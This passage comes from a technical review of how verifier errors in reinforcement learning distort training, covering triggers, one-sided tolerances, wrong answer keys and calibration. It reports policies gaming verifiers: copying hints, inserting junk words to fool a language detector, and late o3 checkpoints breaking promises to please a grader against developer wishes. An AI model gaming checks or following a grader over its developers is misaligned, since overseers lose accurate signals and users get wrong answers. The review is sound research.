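Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They score a sample of outputs with the exact verifier, compute each output's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the outputs that contain the trigger. This average is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the others, and negative if they are right less often. To see how conditional advantage relates to the outcome, they did one training run for each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

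| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that came with right answers led to plateaus. Two phrases came with wrong answers. The rarer one did no harm because the policy learned to solve the sums without using it. The more common one ruined training because the policy repeated the prompt's instructions, which contain the phrase, and never gave an answer.

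Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. True advantages average zero within a group, so this product is the covariance between using the trigger and being right. However, it does not rank the outcomes correctly. The products for the four phrases, from top to bottom, are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The phrase at −0.008 did less harm than one with a positive product, while the phrase at −0.017 was disastrous. Egashira and colleagues keep the two factors separate, which describes their results better.

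For an error to distort learning, the policy must also be able to produce the outputs that are wrongly rewarded, and the verifier must reward them consistently. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that wrongly accepted "python" had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policies did not exploit the error and learned almost normally. Rewarding outputs of a certain length usually only delayed learning, presumably because a policy cannot easily control the length of its outputs. An error in the verifier's model of the domain meets the consistency condition because the same case always gets the same verdict.

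The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But all the experiments used the same kind of sum, and the researchers chose the triggers themselves.

### One-sided errors

One of these experiments bears directly on physical models. A verifier that accepts answers within 10% of the right one accepts errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues cut this range in half, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. Although the one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, training went worse, especially for OLMo, and could collapse where training with the two-sided verifier had only stalled.

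One-sided errors in a verifier may push the policy steadily towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose, for example, that a policy's answers scatter evenly within 5% of the value it aims at. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the right answer on either side, a policy that aims at the right answer is always rewarded and gains nothing by aiming elsewhere. If the verifier accepts only answers between the right one and 10% above it, aiming at the right answer earns a reward half the time, while aiming 5% too high earns it every time.

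Physical approximations often err in one direction. A simulation without friction or drag makes objects move too far or too fast, so the range of answers it accepts is off-centre in the same direction across tasks. Rounding errors in the simulator's arithmetic are more likely to fall on both sides. If the result carries over from sums to physics, a biased simulator with a small error could do more damage than an unbiased one with a larger error, and a developer who compared only their average errors would choose the wrong one. The bias can also be large enough to exclude the right answer from the accepted range, which never happened in the experiment.

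### How accepted errors crowd out right answers

Even when a verifier accepts every right output, accepted errors can displace them. Moya and colleagues derive the condition for this. They divide outputs into three groups: right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H), and rejected ones (N). Let p_G and p_H be the probabilities of the first two groups. Let p be their sum, the total probability of acceptance, and let q = p_H/p be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. They follow the log-odds of an accepted error against a right output,

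z = log(p_H / p_G),

which rises exactly when q rises.

For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, the direction in which a change of the parameters θ raises that logarithm fastest. Training follows the gradient of the average reward, g. Since z is a difference of two logarithms, it changes at the rate

dz/dt = (s_H − s_G) · g.

The reward gradient is itself a mixture of the groups' gradients. Acceptance can rise through right outputs or through accepted errors, which gives g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]. It can equally be described as a fall in rejections, which gives g = −(1 − p)s_N. Combining the two and substituting the result into the equation for z leads to

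dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

Accepted errors gain on right outputs whenever the bracket is positive. Its second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common reinforce themselves. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive if the changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right outputs. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, right outputs gain on accepted errors.

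Consider a policy with just three possible outputs, each with its own adjustable score, where a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The right output has probability 0.1, the accepted error 0.3 and the rejected output 0.6. Then p is 0.4 and q is 0.75. The bias term is 1.5 and the leakage term is −1, so the bracket is 0.5. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.24 gives a growth rate of 0.12. For this kind of policy the formula simplifies to

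dz/dt = (p_H − p_G)(1 − p) = (0.3 − 0.1)(1 − 0.4) = 0.12.

The verifier rewards the right output and the accepted error equally, so the more common one gains share only because it is more common. Rad and colleagues likewise found that, among equally rewarded outputs under GRPO, the one most probable at the start eventually displaces the rest. If the starting probabilities of the right output and the accepted error were swapped, the right output would displace the error.

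The right output does not lose at once. Following the equations forward gives these values:

| Verifier reward (p) | Accepted error | Right output (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.097 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.038 |

At first, the policy produces both accepted outputs, the right one and the error, more often and the rejected output less often. The true reward improves, so someone who checked early would conclude that training was working. When few rejected outputs remain, the accepted error can become more common only by replacing the right output.

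When a verifier's model of the domain is wrong, it matters how often the policy gives each answer before training. Many verifiers use standard approximations, and language models learn from textbooks that use the same ones, so the answer that such a verifier wrongly accepts may well be the policy's usual answer before training begins.

The simplified formula applies only when each output has its own score. In a neural network all outputs share parameters, and leakage can take other values. Moya and colleagues also assume exact gradients, and they note that the condition holds only for the policy at a given moment. They tested a small Qwen language model on a task that involved replacing a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture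 of 30% right outputs, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected outputs. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Right outputs and copied hints had started with equal shares, so the three-output formula predicts no change in the odds between them. The model probably shifted towards copying because copying is easier to learn than applying the rules.

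### Errors that did little harm

In the experiments above, researchers introduced the verifier errors on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests as the verifier in one group of runs and the added tests in the other. Zhang chose the main analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards.

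The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but on tasks not used in training the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the harm. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed at about 15% throughout. It did not grow in runs of twice the length with two other models either, although only one of these checks was sensitive enough to be convincing. Because the additional tests have faults of their own, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that about 48% were actually wrong, so training had rewarded more than a thousand real mistakes with hardly any measurable effect on ability.

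The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. In the largest source of false positives, all 55 programs he confirmed as wrong differed from one another, and he found no sign of deliberate tricks. He concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

This is good evidence that false positives can be fairly harmless, and it comes from a more realistic setting than sums with a magic word. But training changed the models' ability so little that it had limited room to do damage, which is an important weakness in a test of distortion. Even the runs with the better tests gained less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, whereas Egashira and colleagues' models went from about 20% to around 90% with an exact verifier.

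Gupta and Joshi's criterion, whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, would reconcile these results. Zhang's natural errors are hard to reproduce across tasks, because a missing test rewards one mistake in one program, and a policy that learns to make that mistake gains nothing on the next task. The artificial errors are easier to reproduce, since the word "python" earns a reward on every sum and copying the hint earns one on every prompt. An error in the verifier's model of the domain is more like the artificial errors in this respect. If a simulator leaves out drag, a policy that also ignores drag earns a reward for doing so on every task where drag matters.

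That is still an inference, and none of these studies ran the experiment that could test it. The experiment would compare two verifiers with the same number of persistent wrong verdicts, one that leaves a single term out of its physics and one whose errors are scattered over unrelated tasks. The policy would also have to improve substantially under a correct verifier, so that any loss would be visible. If only the verifier with the missing term did serious harm, a shared cause would explain why Zhang's results differ from the others. If neither verifier did, the artificial triggers probably exaggerate the danger.

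## When the verifier rejects true answers

False negatives seem less harmful than false positives. A verifier that rejects a right answer withholds a reward but does not reward a mistake, so the policy should still learn the task, only later. Gupta and Joshi write that false negatives "remove learning signal rather than reward wrong behavior", though they add that this has a drawback.

The argument assumes that some version of the right answer passes the verifier, that the policy produces that version often enough for training to reinforce it, and that switching to it does not make the policy less skilled.

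### Policies that found another way to answer

Egashira and colleagues provide the best evidence for the argument. In some of their arithmetic runs, the verifier rejected right answers that contained the common LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. In others, it rejected right answers that lacked it. The table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
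|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers with the code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

In three of the four runs with a format rule, the policy dropped the rejected format and finished within a point of the result for an exact verifier. The fourth, OLMo's run with the second rule, finished about nine points short after 500 steps. Random rejections hurt both models more than either format rule did, presumably because a policy can learn to avoid a rejected format but not random rejections.

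A more extreme verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first that was nearly all of them, so the policies had almost nothing to learn from. Qwen then started answering in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than they had under the format rules.

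False negatives can do more harm when combined with false positives. When the verifier rejected English and accepted any other output containing "Certainly", Qwen was just delayed, because its Chinese answers rarely included the word, but OLMo's performance collapsed completely. OLMo had only stalled when the verifier accepted "Certainly" without rejecting English.

### Errors of form and errors of substance

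In all these experiments, the policy could keep its answer and change how it wrote it. It could do the same with a verifier that uses the right physics for the light ball, with a reference time of 3.60 seconds, but cannot parse milliseconds. Such a verifier rejects "3,600 ms" and accepts "3.60 s". This is an error of form, so the policy can switch to seconds without changing its answer.

The verifier that uses the vacuum formula rejects the true answer, 3.60 seconds, in every unit and language. Its error is one of substance, so the policy can earn a reward only by giving a false answer. The argument that false rejections only delay learning therefore fails at its first assumption, and longer training makes the problem worse.

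Egashira and colleagues mention that rewording does not help when a verifier rejects every answer from some domain. They conclude that training in that domain can at best plateau, because the verifier provides no useful signal. The vacuum verifier, by contrast, provides a signal that favours the wrong answer.

Sometimes a problem has several right answers and the verifier recognizes only one. A policy can pass by giving that answer, so training need not teach it anything false, but it does teach the policy to stop giving the other right answers.

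### Eight answers about a light ball

Suppose the policy answers the light-ball question eight times. Six outputs ignore drag and give 3.03 seconds, and two include it and give 3.60. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Outputs | Verifier reward | True reward | Advantage of each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.03 s | 6 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 |
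| 3.60 s | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |

Training pushes each true answer down three times as hard as it pushes each false one up. The total push is the same in both directions (2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.46), but the downward push is divided among fewer answers. If only one output in the group were true, its advantage would be −2.65.

The same arithmetic can be harmless when the verifier rejects a true answer only because of its form. If the six accepted outputs contained "3.60 s" and the two rejected ones contained "3,600 ms", training would make the answer in milliseconds less likely and the same answer in seconds more likely.

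If all eight outputs give 3.60 seconds, the verifier rejects them all and the policy learns nothing from the group. This task therefore doesn't push a policy that always includes drag away from the true answer. But if a policy leaves out drag and answers 3.03 seconds in one of every hundred outputs, about 8% of groups of eight will contain that answer. In a group with one such answer, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven true answers gets −0.38.

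### Answer keys that exclude the truth

The closest measured case is in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang took 12,769 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered wrongly and trained the same model on them, using its wrong answers as the reference answers. The verifier therefore rejected the right answer to each problem and accepted a mistake the model was already prone to make. The light-ball example has the same structure if the policy's usual answer ignores drag.

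The trained model still did better than the untrained one with a single attempt at each new problem. With several attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training, whereas a model trained on correct answers solved more. Apparently some right answers that the model used to reach occasionally had become too rare to appear.

Zhu and Kang also tried random reference answers, such as an arbitrary whole number up to 1,000. Nearly every output fails this check, so most groups have no effect on training. Yet accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8% below the untrained model's. The likely cause is the occasional lucky match, which gives a worthless answer a very large advantage.

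Answer keys are also sometimes wrong by accident. BIRD is a widely used dataset for translating questions into SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The difference between form and substance also affects which remedies work. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction that estimates the false negative rate and adjusts the updates for it. When the verifier's rejections depended on format, the correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers, even with the true error rates. An adjustment based on overall rates cannot identify which rejected answers were right.

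### How often verifiers reject right answers

Most audits of false negatives concern mathematics. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. A widely used rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 answers that had passed its format check. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference, and both marked 38.5% of them correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models about only one.

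The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts. They tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a stronger, 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Checker | Recall on four mathematics datasets | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 78–92% | 35% |
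| Qwen-Math | 86–95% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 88–95% | 47% |

On the science questions, which also cover fields such as finance, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the right answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of right answers when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong models can solve and that the checkers' rules handle badly. A verifier that works well early in training may therefore reject a larger share of right answers as the policy improves.

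Most of the rejected answers in these audits were correct but written in an unexpected form. One checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. Another treated the inequality k < −5 as different from the interval (−∞, −5). Xu and colleagues found that differences in wording were the most common cause of these rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

This does not show that errors of substance are rare. Both groups counted an answer as right if it agreed with the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, their method records the rejection of a true answer as correct. Xu and colleagues' judges noticed three wrong reference answers, but the audit was not designed to find them. Applying the same method to the vacuum verifier would reveal no false negatives for the light ball.

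*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports a case where false negatives were concentrated on hard problems. The verifier, the language model GPT-4o, rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. It judged solutions without seeing a reference answer, often by working out its own answer and comparing the two. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false negatives involved a mistake in its own answer. These are errors of substance, since the verifier rejected a correct solution for contradicting its own wrong answer. But the wrong answer came from a slip in one calculation, not a fixed theory, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy against the verifier.

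Rejecting right answers does more harm on hard problems because the policy produces few of them. Suppose it solves a problem 5% of the time and writes outputs in groups of eight. With a perfect verifier, about 34% of groups contain an accepted output. If the verifier independently rejects 49% of right answers, that falls to about 19%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. Early on, their checker found no right answer for about 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges found none for 35%.

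### What repairing these errors achieves

Rejecting correct answers because of their form seems to lower a model's final performance as well as slow its training. Xu and colleagues tested this with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines every answer the rule-based checker rejects. Adding it raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one Qwen model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

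Much of the gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The first model's score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points. The second model gained 1.6 points on those three. These smaller gains may be underestimates, because Xu and colleagues graded the three benchmarks with the original checker, which could again have rejected right answers in unusual forms. But they also trained on 5,000 problems chosen because they had produced false negatives, which probably made the repair look more valuable than it would be on an ordinary training set.

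Huang and colleagues likewise added a language model to a rule-based checker, which raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Further training did not close the gap. A similar fix raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%. Even a verifier that errs only about the form of answers can therefore lower a policy's performance after a training run of practical length.

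The repair can also introduce a worse error. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned another judge to recognize more right answers, and the policy learned to produce meaningless text that the judge marked correct. The policy's science score fell to 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

### Tests that reject working programs

In programming, a test can reject a valid solution because it requires a detail that was not in the task description. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a repair must pass. Expert engineers had already screened it for faulty tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

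OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the audited problems, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not request. For example, one task asks for a change to the diagrams that the tool pylint draws of a program's structure. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a program that produces the right diagrams but names its function differently fails immediately. OpenAI chose to audit problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of it.

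The missing name is an error of form, because the same program would pass with one function renamed. The argument that such errors merely delay learning also assumes that the policy will sometimes produce the accepted form by chance. A policy can easily stumble on a different number format, but it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name. It may instead remember the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an unstated parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI was evaluating finished models, but training on tests like these would presumably also reward memory over repair skill.

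OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests are again among the main causes, alongside tests that check too little.

### What a policy stops producing

Errors of substance make the verifier reject true answers that disagree with its model. These include results outside the range where the model is valid and legal exceptions missing from a set of encoded rules. Unconventional methods are at less risk if the verifier checks only the final answer, because an accepted number passes however it was derived. They are at risk if the verifier also checks the method, or if the method is unusual because it corrects the standard approximation.

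The table shows how the loss could spread in a hypothetical training set where nine in ten tasks concern the dense ball and the rest concern the light one. It compares a policy that always includes drag with one that never does.

| Policy | Answer for dense ball | Answer for light ball | Average verifier reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always includes drag | 3.05 s | 3.60 s | 0.9 | 1.0 |
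| Never includes drag | 3.03 s | 3.03 s | 1.0 | 0.9 |

For the dense ball, both answers are within 5% of the true time, and both pass. The verifier distinguishes the policies only on the light ball, where it rewards the wrong one. A policy could learn to leave out drag only for light balls. It could also learn to leave out drag everywhere, which is simpler and earns the same reward, but would then give wrong answers about parachutes or falling leaves, which never appeared in training. Nobody has yet measured which of these happens with a verifier whose physics is wrong.

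It is also unclear how completely such answers disappear. Zhu and Kang's results when the model gets several attempts at each problem suggest a real loss, but reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a policy's answers even when every verdict is right. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen model, sampled at a low temperature, solved 93.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 91.0% after training with an exact verifier. A true answer that has become rare may also return when a user explicitly asks for drag to be included, because training against the verifier does not necessarily erase what the model knows.

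Developers can remove unusual cases before the policy unlearns them. Xu and colleagues note that training sets often leave out problems whose answers are hard to check. Some algorithms, including the DAPO method that Egashira and colleagues used, also discard groups in which every output has the same reward. If a policy gives the true time for the light ball in all eight outputs, the verifier rejects all eight, and the rewards are the same as for a task that is too hard for the policy.

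## Confidence and belief after training on wrong verdicts

A policy that no longer gives the true time for the light ball could still warn its users by expressing doubt about its answer. Language models can state a confidence with each answer, and developers have begun to train these confidence estimates with reinforcement learning. A policy is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But training can compare the stated confidence only with the verifier's verdict, so the policy learns how likely an answer is to pass, which may differ from how likely it is to be true.

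### What a reward for confidence teaches

Suppose the policy states a confidence c between 0 and 1 and receives the reward −(V − c)², where V is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. If the verifier accepts the answer with probability p, the average reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is greatest when c = p. So the policy does best by stating p, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer. The formula does not include the true reward.

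*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds this term to the ordinary verifier reward, so the total reward is V − (V − c)². With c = p the average total is p², so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to pass. The paper proves this for the probability that an answer is correct, and in its experiments an answer counts as correct if a program matches it to a stored one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages, the match had to be exact. The average gap between confidence and success there was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward, at nearly the same accuracy. The new reward therefore made the policy's confidence much better at predicting the program's verdicts, but this improvement applies to the truth only as far as the verdicts are right.

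Later work also assumes that the verifier's verdicts are correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, call the verifier's output a "correctness label" and measure calibration against it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also scores correctness against a reference answer. This is reasonable for mathematics problems with reliable answer keys.

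### Random errors lower confidence, but model errors can raise it

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, at the rates of 10% false positives and 25% false negatives used earlier. A policy that is certain its answer is right should then state 75% confidence, and one that is certain its answer is wrong should state 10%. Anyone who knew the two error rates could convert these numbers back to the policy's confidence that its answer is right.

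*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, a 2021 analysis of classifiers, proves that a model trained on noisy labels with a scoring rule that rewards true probabilities learns the probabilities of the noisy labels, even when it remains accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that random label errors also spoil the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and notes that designing a better rule would require a model of the errors.

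In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier's confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy after training on clean labels. With random errors in 20% of the labels, its confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy, and with errors in 40%, it was 24.3 points below. Each noisy setting had only one run. The data used to adjust the confidences also contained wrong labels, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels in training from their effect on the adjustment.

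The vacuum verifier has the opposite effect. The policy again never includes drag, and 90% of its tasks concern the dense ball and 10% the light one. The verifier accepts every answer, so the policy scores best by reporting 100% confidence on every task. That confidence is perfectly calibrated to the verifier's verdicts, but the policy is right on only 90% of tasks and always wrong about the light ball.

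An engineer whose audit found 90% accuracy might scale every confidence down to 90%. Average confidence would then match accuracy, but the policy would still assign 90% confidence to each wrong answer about the light ball. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No other rescaling would help either, because the policy assigns the same confidence to its answers about both balls.

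The combined reward also penalizes a policy that knows the truth and reports its confidence honestly. For the light ball, it pays as follows.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3.03 s (false) | 100% | 1 |
| 3.03 s (false) | 0% | 0 |
| 3.60 s (true) | 0% | 0 |
| 3.60 s (true) | 100% | −1 |

Here a confident false answer scores two points higher than a confident true one, compared with a one-point gap between false and true answers under ordinary RLVR.

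Training can strongly correct even slight doubt. Suppose four outputs all give 3.03 seconds, three with 100% confidence and one with 90%. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the doubtful output gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. A group with one rejected answer and three accepted ones would produce the same advantages.

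### How far real models follow this incentive

Language models tend to state high confidence before any training on wrong verdicts. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, and that most wrong answers came with high confidence. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They prove that training changes the probability of a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that rarely expresses doubt has few chances to learn when to express it.

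This suggests that confidence could stay too high on light balls even with a verifier that includes drag. The vacuum verifier rewards a value close to the one models start with, so they have little to unlearn.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning to give it a wider range of confidences. The target confidence for each answer is the average of its verdict and the policy's success rate on that question. This improved calibration with five training methods, but the targets reflect the verifier's errors. If six of eight answers are 3.03 seconds and the other two are 3.60, the policy's success rate according to the vacuum verifier is 75%. The target is then 87.5% for the false answer and 37.5% for the true one.

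Training can make a model more confident even when the reward ignores confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out that the ordinary reward ignores confidence, so the policy isn't rewarded for being less confident when it is wrong.

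Some methods try to repair calibration when labels are unreliable. *LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to a label when the classifier's score contradicts it, which improved calibration on several tabular datasets. The method relies on the classifier being right where the label is wrong. A policy that has learned the vacuum answer agrees with the vacuum verifier, so the method would find no contradiction.

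### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

A stated confidence of 100% doesn't show what the policy has learned about falling balls, because three quite different policies could all answer 3.03 seconds. A belief here means information that shapes a policy's outputs across many tasks, including tasks that never mention it directly.

- False belief: the policy has adopted the verifier's model and treats air resistance as negligible.
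- Playing to the verifier: the policy still represents the effect of drag but gives the answer that passes.
- Habit: the policy applies √(2h/g) whenever a question looks like the training tasks, with no general view about air behind it.

All three can earn full reward in training. They differ once the policy faces other tasks.

| Test | False belief | Playing to the verifier | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
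| A user asks for the light ball's speed after a 45-metre fall | 29.7 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 18.9 m/s, unless the habit extends to speeds |
| A user asks how much a parachute slows a fall | Understates the effect | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| The policy learns that the grader now uses stopwatch readings | Still 3.03 s | Switches to 3.60 s | Still 3.03 s |

The speed question is a useful test because a ball dropped from rest cannot exceed its terminal speed, and 29.7 m/s is above the light ball's terminal speed of 20 m/s.

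The right repair also depends on which explanation is correct. A policy that gives the answers the verifier rewards may give the true time if a user makes clear that measured times count. A habit may do little damage outside its usual format, but a false belief could affect designs and explanations unrelated to the original exercise.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, describes a training problem in which the correct area of a triangle was 24 cm², but a wrong label had given the model more reward for answering 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and eventually submitted 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with wrong labels.

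Anthropic's researchers traced the answer through the network's internal activity. They found that a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) promoting the output "48" was already active while the model processed the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which translates internal activity into text, produced text calling the problem a classic whose "standard answer is 48". Anthropic concludes that the model had memorized the wrong answer.

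This is good evidence that the model had learned a habit in that case. Its geometry was intact, so it had not acquired a false belief about triangles. The text also doesn't look like an attempt to please a grader, since the model kept trying to write 24.

The triangle example is weaker evidence about a verifier that omits drag. A policy can learn only a number from a single wrong label for a triangle, whereas the vacuum formula is a rule that earns reward on many tasks. Thrashing also reveals only cases where the policy still does the right calculation and the result conflicts with the rewarded answer. A policy that had come to believe the vacuum formula would calculate 3.03 seconds and write it without thrashing.

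In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in only about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, and Anthropic now attributes it more broadly to memorized sequences, so wrong labels are one of several causes.

### Beliefs about what the grader wants

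To play to the verifier, a policy must represent what earns a reward separately from what it should otherwise do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

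They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. The 87% was close to the later version's rate before it read any documents, which suggests it already acted as though completion was what counted.

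The documents set the grader against a second authority, which rules out an innocent explanation for a model doing what the grader likes. A model that learned only that graders like a certain style of code might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues found models making this kind of inference in preliminary experiments. When they trained a model to please a known party, the method correctly identified that party.

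These results show that long reinforcement learning runs can produce policies that follow what the grader would reward against their developers' wishes. However, the tests concerned promises and coding style, so they don't establish that a policy would state a value for a physical quantity that it represents as false. The documents also told the models explicitly what the grader would reward. A policy trained against the vacuum verifier would have to infer from rewards alone that the verifier ignores drag.

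### Training on wrong labels

Experiments with wrong answer keys more closely resemble training on false verdicts about facts, but they reveal less about belief. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on its own wrong answers, it received on average 149% more reward than a model trained on right ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang describe this as a "confirmation bias loop" in which training rewards and entrenches existing errors.

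On new problems, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its solutions were shorter than those of the model trained on clean data, at 932 tokens versus 1,343 on the hardest benchmark. This looks more like a change in habits than the adoption of a false theory, though the wrong answers came from many unrelated mistakes, so there was no false theory to adopt. The study measured accuracy and length but did not test what the model would conclude elsewhere.

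*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) seems reassuring. It reports that a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model had started at 4.8%, so it learned a great deal despite the errors. It learned nothing when the verdicts on half the questions were reversed.

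Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are a poor stand-in for the deterministic checkers that developers use. Reversals also affect questions at random and reward every wrong answer to them. The policy therefore can't tell from a question whether it is affected, and no single false rule explains the rewards. In the light-ball example, the policy can see that the affected questions are the ones about light balls, and the vacuum formula explains every verdict.

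*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce an output that matches it, and inactive otherwise. The vacuum answer is active for any model that has learned school physics.

### How deeply implanted facts take hold

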